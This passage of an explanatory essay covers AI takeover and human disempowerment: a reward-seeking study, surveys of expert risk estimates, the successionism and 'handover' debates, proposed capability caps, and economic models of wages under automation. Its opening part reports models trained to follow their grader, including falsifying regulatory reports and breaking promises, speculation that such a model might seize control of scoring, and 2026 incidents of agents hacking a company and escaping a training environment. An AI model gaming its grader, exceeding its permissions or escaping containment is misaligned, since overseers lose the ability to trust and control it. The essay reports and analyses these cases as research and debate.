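A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. As training went on, the models also followed the grader more when the choice was harmless, such as between two ways of writing code. Their tendency to side with other authorities, such as users or company leaders, changed much less. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models that others had trained to cheat on tests, and in one of them the difference rose from 33 points to 86.

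This is good evidence for the second step of the takeover argument, because training meant to improve a model's abilities also made it give more weight to the grader. But the versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. It is also only slight evidence for the third step, since breaking a promise to finish a programming task is far less extreme than seizing power.

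The 9 per cent figure is somewhat reassuring. A model that follows the grader will stay honest as long as people control the grader and can make it reward honesty. The researchers worry about what such a model would do with no grader present, or with a grader that can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. The model could also score highly on safety tests for the wrong reason, so a high score would no longer distinguish it from an aligned model. The researchers suggest that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the scoring.

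AI agents have also exceeded their permissions outside such experiments. In the summer of 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These incidents don't mean the agents wanted lasting power.

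*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised much of the research on AI scheming. It compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers hoping for a particular result read too much into striking anecdotes. It found that many AI studies lacked proper comparison groups and were too quick to describe models as having wishes and plans. Anthropic itself noted in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's models, that designing such scenarios involves an enormous number of choices. The July 2026 study meets part of this criticism because it compares two copies of a model that differ only in what they believe.

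### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the danger depend heavily on the question asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction and about any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

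| Question | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause that outcome? | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| Will future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years? | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Experts, 2022 | 3% |
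| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100? | Experts, 2022 | 12% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |

The 10 per cent answer should not be higher than the 5 per cent answer above it, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture. The averages are also much higher than the medians. The average answer to the first question was 16 per cent, because a minority of researchers thought disaster quite likely.

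The superforecasters who gave human extinction a low probability also largely ruled out what AI achieved in mathematics by 2025. That is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less. But people can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Public discussion of AI risk often leaves out how control would pass to AI. In September 2026 a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew millions of readers to the subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers put the odds of "AI catastrophe" at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far more, without giving a date or a definition. In 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 per cent, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*.

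Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, estimated in April 2023 that there was a 22 per cent chance that people would build AI systems that take over, and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die as a result, which implies that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *AI #194*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, also quotes him as seeing a "material risk" of takeover within six to twelve months. Neither quotation gives a probability, and the 2023 estimate had no deadline, so Christiano may have changed his mind more about when a takeover could happen than about whether it will.

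### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumptions behind the takeover argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted. They argue that intelligence is not the same as power, and that humans are powerful mainly because of their institutions and tools, including AI. In their view, an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI, not with an unaided person.

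They also doubt that anyone would give an unreliable system control of something important. A system would first have to prove itself in less important work, and companies whose products failed there would lose customers. Safety would not depend on alignment alone, because engineers can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it and build in ways to cut it off, just as aircraft designers plan for the failure of any single part.

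Their argument about trust assumes that behaviour in minor tasks is a good guide to behaviour in major ones. The reward-seeking study casts some doubt on this, because a model that behaves well because it is being graded might build an excellent record and then act differently when nobody is grading it. Companies are also less patient than the argument requires, and have already given AI agents enough access to cause the incidents of 2026.

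In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such systems will come soon, which is the first step of the takeover argument, and less about what would follow. Klainerman, who also doubts the first step, compares self-sustaining AI improvement to the attempt to make a living cell from chemicals. Researchers have produced many of the cell's components over seventy years but still can't get them to keep one another going.

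Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the premises of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including arguments for 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about the current facts. In one pair they compare closely, both speakers also treat extinction as unacceptable. The optimist, AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects people to have AI assistants that protect them from manipulation by other AI systems. He adds that countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough, and that new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The pessimist, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or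 more without a single bug.

LeCun's defence works only if the assistants are aligned, which is part of what he and Yampolskiy dispute. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that no technology has ever come with. People fly in aircraft whose software has bugs, because most bugs are harmless and engineers can fix the rest after an accident. The comparison supports LeCun unless a single mistake with AI could be irreversible, in which case it supports Yampolskiy.

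### People who would welcome a successor

Some people think AI should replace humans, or that it would be no tragedy if it did. Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, wrote in *Robot* (1999) that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He was not much alarmed that they might displace us from existence, because he saw them as ourselves in a more powerful form.

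Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. Only the last reason is about displacement, and it is the weakest, since the most intelligent humans don't usually rule the others. Even if all four are true, they don't make succession good, and Sutton argues separately for welcoming it. He thinks people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it, and he regards the change from life that copies itself to life that designs its successors as a great stage in the history of the universe.

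Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, would accept only a "worthy successor" to humanity, a mind so capable and morally valuable that you would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. It would need to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Faggella compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. He supports international limits on AI development because he thinks the present race is unlikely to produce a worthy successor.

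The most serious argument for this view begins with the claim that pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever species feels it. The same seems true of the value of joy, love and understanding. If belonging to a particular species has no value in itself, an artificial mind with the same experiences would matter as much as a human one. Artificial minds might also have much richer experiences and be far more numerous. A future full of them could then contain more of everything valuable than any human future, even if no humans were left.

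Many people who want humanity to survive would accept most of this. They would dispute the last step, from the claim that other minds could matter as much as ours to the claim that those minds are entitled to replace us. People aren't entitled to take their neighbours' house just because they are happier and wiser than their neighbours.

In an October 2026 post, Musk described superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Musk had used the same image as a warning in 2014, when he hoped that humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) infers that he has accepted this possibility. The post is too short to settle this, since Musk doesn't say whether humans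 would still exist afterwards. Teslo also cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose.

### Objections to replacing humanity

An obvious objection to AI succeeding humanity is that nobody has agreed to it. A few thousand people build the most advanced AI, but billions would live with the result or die from it. A successionist could reply that no generation consents to the one that follows it, and that parents don't ask society's permission to have children. This reply is somewhat convincing if everyone alive lives out a full life in freedom and humanity slowly dwindles because people choose to have fewer children, but not at all if the successors take power or lives from people who want to keep them.

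AI might also have no experiences at all. Bostrom described a society of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them as a Disneyland without children. Such a world would be worthless by the successionists' own argument, because they place its value in minds. Klainerman complains that people who expect consciousness to "emerge" from complex machines have given a mystery a scientific-sounding name without explaining it. But nobody has explained how brains produce consciousness either, so the missing explanation doesn't show that machines can't. People would still need to know whether AI was conscious before they handed over the world to it. They couldn't rely on asking it, since training that rewarded claims of rich experience would produce those claims whether or not they were true.

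The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned the idea that loyalty to one's own species is mere prejudice. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to understand us well and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who weighed this conclusion impartially and then helped the aliens remove us would be making a mistake, and could fairly be asked which side they were on. Similarly, people love their own children more than other people's without believing that theirs are objectively worth more. This reasoning supports people who refuse to step aside for AI, though it wouldn't justify mistreating artificial minds that could suffer.

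Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, defended a similar attitude at Harvard in October 2026 and called it "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that humans should continue to run civilisation because they built it, even if AI joins the conversation. The article agrees with his conclusion but finds the argument thin, because Ball didn't identify anything virtuous or valuable in human rule worth preserving. A successionist could make the same objection, since building something doesn't always give people the right to run it for ever.

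In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, argues that the word "successionism" hides a much more common wish in Silicon Valley for posthumans to replace humans. Many people who reject successionism still hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. In Torres's view, they disagree with successionists only about whether our replacements should descend from us. As an example, Torres quotes Amodei's remark that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but accepts that Amodei would probably never publicly call for our species to die out. Some people want posthumans to live alongside humans, but Torres considers this implausible because posthumans would find us useless and in their way.

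Torres is right that people can be hostile to AI successors without being attached to *Homo sapiens*. Vinge himself hoped that humans would become their own successors. But someone can hope that people will have the choice to change and not want unchanged humans to disappear. Torres can treat these as the same position only by predicting that posthumans would not tolerate humans, which many of the people Torres criticises would dispute.

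### The dispute of November 2026

People could also survive but give up control. Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, found that many people in AI considered this outcome, which they call handover, one of the better ones. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

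Ball calls the expectation of such a future the "silent consensus" of his industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, he expects market competition to push people aside.

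The disagreement became public on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. The employees argue from cases like driverless cars that once AI can demonstrably prevent more deaths than any human could, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, including one from February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But she noted that he expects people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

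Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. His post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, compares rule by AI with autocracy. For thousands of years, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if it were true. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused Axios of confusing government by AI with AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

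The distinction is clear for driving a car and for passing a law, but less clear for decisions such as which patient receives a kidney, who gets a loan or what an army attacks. A society could hand these over as separate tasks and find after some years that AI made most of the important decisions, without ever having voted for this. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. People could still hold elections, but they would have little idea what they were choosing between.

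Amodei's rivals took positions close to his. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing all say over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Yet Wang also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. He opposes an outcome that he can't easily see how to avoid, while his company works on the technology that would cause it.

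Critics have attacked this gap between what the executives want and what they are building. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such machines at all, which nobody has voted on. Thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* concludes that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. It considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligence. It discusses a proposal from OpenAI's Boaz Barak for people to use monitoring and aligned AI to keep misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. The plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know how to set one.

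### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of cap in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

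Even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). This concern goes beyond the usual worry about misaligned goals. People who could not follow the AI's reasoning would be unable to tell good advice from bad, so their approval would be a formality. Vinge had a similar fear for humans who give orders to "godlike slaves". But he treated unknowability and displacement as two results of the same event, whereas here unknowability would be a cause of displacement.

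OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually comes next, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. In practice, models predict pieces of words as well as whole words.

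Perplexity is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In a 2022 experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people were worse than small language models at predicting the next piece of a text. By this measure, machines overtook humans years ago, when they could still do very little human work. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have to compare new models with older ones, and someone would have to judge separately at what level people can no longer supervise them. The proposal partly allows for this, since its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

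Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. These problems of agreement and verification also led Vinge to dismiss a ban in 1993. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 follow its grader.

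## How humans could lose their position through economic competition

Humans could lose their dominance even if no AI seized power and nobody decided to give it power. It would be enough for employers to keep choosing AI workers because they were cheaper, and for customers and governments to keep choosing AI services because they were better. In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his paper, Vinge (1993) expected this to begin as the Singularity approached. He wrote that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.

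### The wage ceiling

Suppose employers can buy an hour of AI translation for $4, and it is as good as a human translator's. They won't pay a translator more than $4 for that hour, even if translators used to earn $40. While computers are scarce, the price of AI translation may rise to $15, and translators can charge $15 too. But companies that can provide an hour of translation for $4 and sell it for $15 will add computers, and competition will bring the price back towards $4. In general, if AI can do a job as well as a person and companies can expand the supply of AI freely, the wage for that job can't stay above what the AI costs.

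Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. The wage for a skill then settles at or below

w = A × CEU

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to replace a worker in the most demanding task they can do, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. If replacing a worker takes 5 units, and each unit could produce $2 of value an hour elsewhere, the ceiling on the worker's wage, A × CEU, is $10 an hour. Better software that needed only one unit would lower the ceiling to $2. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the job frees computers for other work.

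People might pay extra for a human nurse or therapist. Restrepo doubts that this preference is unlimited, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He expects people to keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. But wages for that work are also limited, because companies would automate it if wages rose above the cost of automation. Wages could exceed that cost only where customers insisted on a human at any price, and workers who had lost other jobs would compete for those positions.

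In Restrepo's model, labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. It can't exceed human brains' share of the combined computing power of people and machines. He estimates that today's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and one brain 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the power of all computers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, machines would match human brains in about 12 years and have 99 per cent of the total in about 17. At the higher figure, both dates would come about five years later. The calculation assumes that software already exists that can do everything people do.

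### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose that an AI machine and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Reports | or meals |
|---|---|---|
| AI machine | 100 | 10 |
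| Person | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 reports to make a meal, while the person gives up only one. Suppose they trade at 5 reports for a meal. The person cooks for an hour and receives 5 reports instead of writing 1. The machine's owner gets a meal for 5 reports instead of 10. Both gain, and they would still gain if the machine became a thousand times faster at both jobs.

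The principle doesn't show whether the person can live on the proceeds. It is most reassuring when the number of machines is fixed, because a machine that spends an hour cooking could have written 100 reports in that time. But if anyone can run another machine for $5 an hour, machines will supply meals at 50 cents and reports at 5 cents. The person should still cook, because an hour of cooking earns 50 cents, enough to buy 10 reports. No machine owner would offer a better exchange rate, so the person receives the whole gain from trade. Even so, an eight-hour day earns only $4. If companies want the land for data centres and this raises the price of a room to $10 a day, the person can't afford to live there.

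Restrepo explains why AI wouldn't specialise and leave the rest of the work to humans, as some people expect. If AI and people each began with half of the essential work, the amount AI did would grow with the number of computers, while the amount people did would stay the same. The economy could keep growing only if computers took on the human half as well. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage allows for this, because a country that is much larger than its trading partner may make both goods, and the larger country's costs then determine the prices of both.

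Restrepo also argues that workers as a group wouldn't earn less than they did before AI, as long as labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Any group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would stay in the wider economy only if it paid them at least as much. As the person in the example shows, this can fail because the workers would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges the exception but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise combined, which would help workers who owned land.

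In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and reduce labour's share of income. Whether wages rose or fell would depend partly on how important natural resources were.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose wage fell below their cost of living. In England their numbers peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, some seventy years after the first passenger railways. Trains had increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Then lorries and tractors took over that work too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who gives these figures in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), notes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that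 wage was too low to pay for its feed.

The comparison with horses is good on wages but poor on what happens to those who can't earn them. Horses could do only a few jobs and couldn't train for new ones. They owned nothing and had no vote, and their owners decided how many to breed and how many to slaughter. People who can't earn a living may still have savings, relatives, or a government that taxes the machines on their behalf. Humans, unlike horses, are also the economy's customers. The history of horses therefore doesn't imply that humans would die out, though it does suggest that employment can hold up for decades while the technology that will end it is spreading.

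### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson gave the most detailed description of such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that whole brain emulation arrives before any other kind of human-level AI, and calls each copied mind an em. Most ems in his scenario are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

A company that needs another engineer can copy an em, so competition drives an em's wage down to roughly the cost of the hardware, energy and space it needs. Wages near subsistence were also normal for most of human history. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek says that land used to be the scarce resource and people were expendable. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce resource, and AI could reverse this by letting factories produce labour. Before industry, population took generations to catch up with a rise in output,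 but the number of ems could catch up as fast as factories could build computers.

Hanson expects the typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human and to spend most of its waking life working. Some ems would be copies made for a task of a few hours, then ended or retired to a slower speed. He expects their economy to double every few weeks or months, partly because growth has jumped twice before. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years since industry began. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and another 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, but Hanson also argues that an economy able to manufacture its workers would no longer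 have to wait for population growth.

Humans can't compete for jobs in this world, and Hanson expects them to live off their investments, like retired people. Those with no investments would depend on charity or taxes. As a group, humans could grow very rich while losing influence. Suppose the economy doubles every month and so grows 4,096-fold in a year. If people spend some of their returns, so that their wealth doubles only nine times for every ten doublings of the economy, they end the year about 1,800 times richer but with less than half their original share. They would also find it hard to supervise what they owned, because a typical em would live through a year in under nine hours.

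The most capable AI of 2026 did not come from copying brains, so Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive first now looks less likely, even if they are feasible. His argument about wages doesn't depend on that assumption, because it applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply. But the social details he describes, such as ems taking pride in their work or missing their friends, do depend on the workers having human minds.

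### Models of wages and employment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the period before AI can do everything. It divides human work into tasks of varying complexity, which machines gradually take over. Automation leaves fewer tasks for people, while investment in equipment and buildings makes their remaining work more valuable. If automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages could also fall sooner, if automation outpaced investment and left too many workers for the remaining tasks.

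In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a model of the American economy up to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, separate cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from all others, and assume that AI directly affects only the cognitive ones. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, which takes time. These are their main assumptions and results for the start of 2030:

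| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
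| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third, so total wages are almost exactly what they would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Electricians and care workers do well because they are scarce, a richer economy needs more of their work, and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. If robots could do their jobs cheaply, the wage ceiling would apply to them too.

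The researchers give no probabilities for the three scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a similar split between workers, in which the price of AI sets the wages of people it can replace while other workers' wages rise. A falling labour share doesn't always mean lower wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Automation raised output by enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. They conclude that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. Their theory also implies that, beyond some point, further falls in labour's share would lower wages,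 and full automation would take the share well below any level in their data.

By September 2026, AI had changed the American labour market only slightly. Korinek and colleagues call its effects "relatively muted" and say the evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations is mixed. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI was suited to about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work. But much of this use already replaced human effort. In about half of the conversations on Anthropic's chat service, and three-quarters of the uses through its interface for programmers, people handed the task over completely.

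These figures can't yet show which scenario is under way, because the three barely differ before 2028. Both the modest and the extreme scenarios have low unemployment in 2026.

### How people could lose influence as institutions stop needing them

Low wages would take power away from workers, but the owners of the machines would still be people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that owners, voters and rulers could lose their influence too. They make six claims:

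1. Economies, governments and other large institutions serve human interests fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
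5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in others.
6. If the process continues, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

People spend the wages they earn, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy. If wages disappeared, companies would sell more to one another and to governments, and AI systems would make more of the decisions about what to build. Suppose consumers direct 70 per cent of all spending today. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, people would be twice as rich but would direct just 14 per cent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people had less than before, for example because AI companies had bought up the land and energy needed to grow food.

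When ideas could spread only through human minds, those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth century and now has almost none. Once AI systems write most of the songs, news and arguments, and discuss them with one another, an idea could spread even if it harmed everyone who believed it. AI companions could also become more appealing than human friends and persuade people to care less about humans staying in charge.

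Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and those people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needed its citizens with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and tend to be less accountable to their people. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Vinge had earlier reported Eric Drexler's blunter point that governments with such technology might decide they "no longer need citizens".

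Elections could continue while this happened. Chin and colleagues say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Voters in such a state could still decide, but they might not understand AI-drafted laws well enough to sense what the government was doing, and strikes would no longer give them a way to act.

The losses could then reinforce one another, even if nobody wanted humans to lose power. Companies that profited from AI would have more money to lobby for weaker rules. Weaker rules would let them replace more workers, which would make the government more dependent on taxes from those companies. People who spent their days with AI companions might come to think that restricting AI was cruel, and vote against it.

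Humans might start to lose their position before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. A team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects its human members' values less well than work they did without AI. Important work could then gradually stop reflecting what people care about, even though a person's name would still be on all of it.

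### Objections and replies

The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. Competition wouldn't force anyone to let AI own property, since an owner can have AI run a business entirely and keep the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. People with money would also still decide which films and news were worth making.

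Ownership and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, and the state might not stay loyal to its citizens. Today someone who loses their savings can still work for wages. Without that option, a single seizure of property would do far more damage. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how the money is used. This example partly supports Davidson, because English kings did not lose their power through a gradual change that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed.

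It's also doubtful that buyers would control culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. Davidson answers that if AI made some people addicted or miserable, others would see how badly they were doing and copy those who were thriving.

He finds it particularly hard to see how the leaders of the strongest states and AI companies would lose power if their AI was aligned. There are only dozens of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger and help them cooperate. He expects power to become concentrated in a small group instead. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

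Even with good advice, leaders might not cooperate. One might accept a lifetime of wealth in exchange for leaving the AI in charge afterwards, and rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. It is also unclear whom a government's AI would obey. An AI that served the president personally would bring the country close to dictatorship, while one that served the state as an institution might overrule any particular official. But these replies don't refute Davidson's main point, because none of them shows that owners and rulers would probably lose out along with everyone else. In his scenario, humans would still be the dominant species, but nearly all of them would have lost their influence.

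Another proposal is to give everyone an AI assistant that serves only them. It could explain a new law, manage their savings and warn them about manipulation. But companies and governments would have assistants too, and could buy much more computing power for theirs. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human. With AI, the gap between the two sides could be much wider. Individuals would also find it harder to act together than the many copies of one company's AI would, though their assistants might help them coordinate.

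Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with more evidence and better AI to help them. Others might say that people should act early, while institutions still depend on them. A strike by dockers or nurses works only if they can't be replaced. Votes would remain effective for longer than strikes if officials and soldiers, or the machines that replaced them, still obeyed elected governments.

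Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it. They also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise set off political upheaval before AI had taken many jobs. These reactions make a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose their position. Resistance might produce good laws, or it might start a conflict that pushes governments to rely on AI even more.

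### Whether competition rules out refusal

People could avoid this by not building such AI, but Vinge thought a ban would only let someone else build it first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. This view is still common among people who build AI. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that "we" could no longer stop superintelligence, though he didn't like where he thought it would lead.

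Vinge's reasoning is persuasive about a country that refuses alone. An agreement between countries changes the calculation. Let G be what a state gains by secretly breaking a ban, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the ban holds when

p > G / (G + L)

Inspectors need to catch more than half of the cheats if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, and more than nine in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty. Vinge in effect assumes the gain is so large that no inspection could be good enough.

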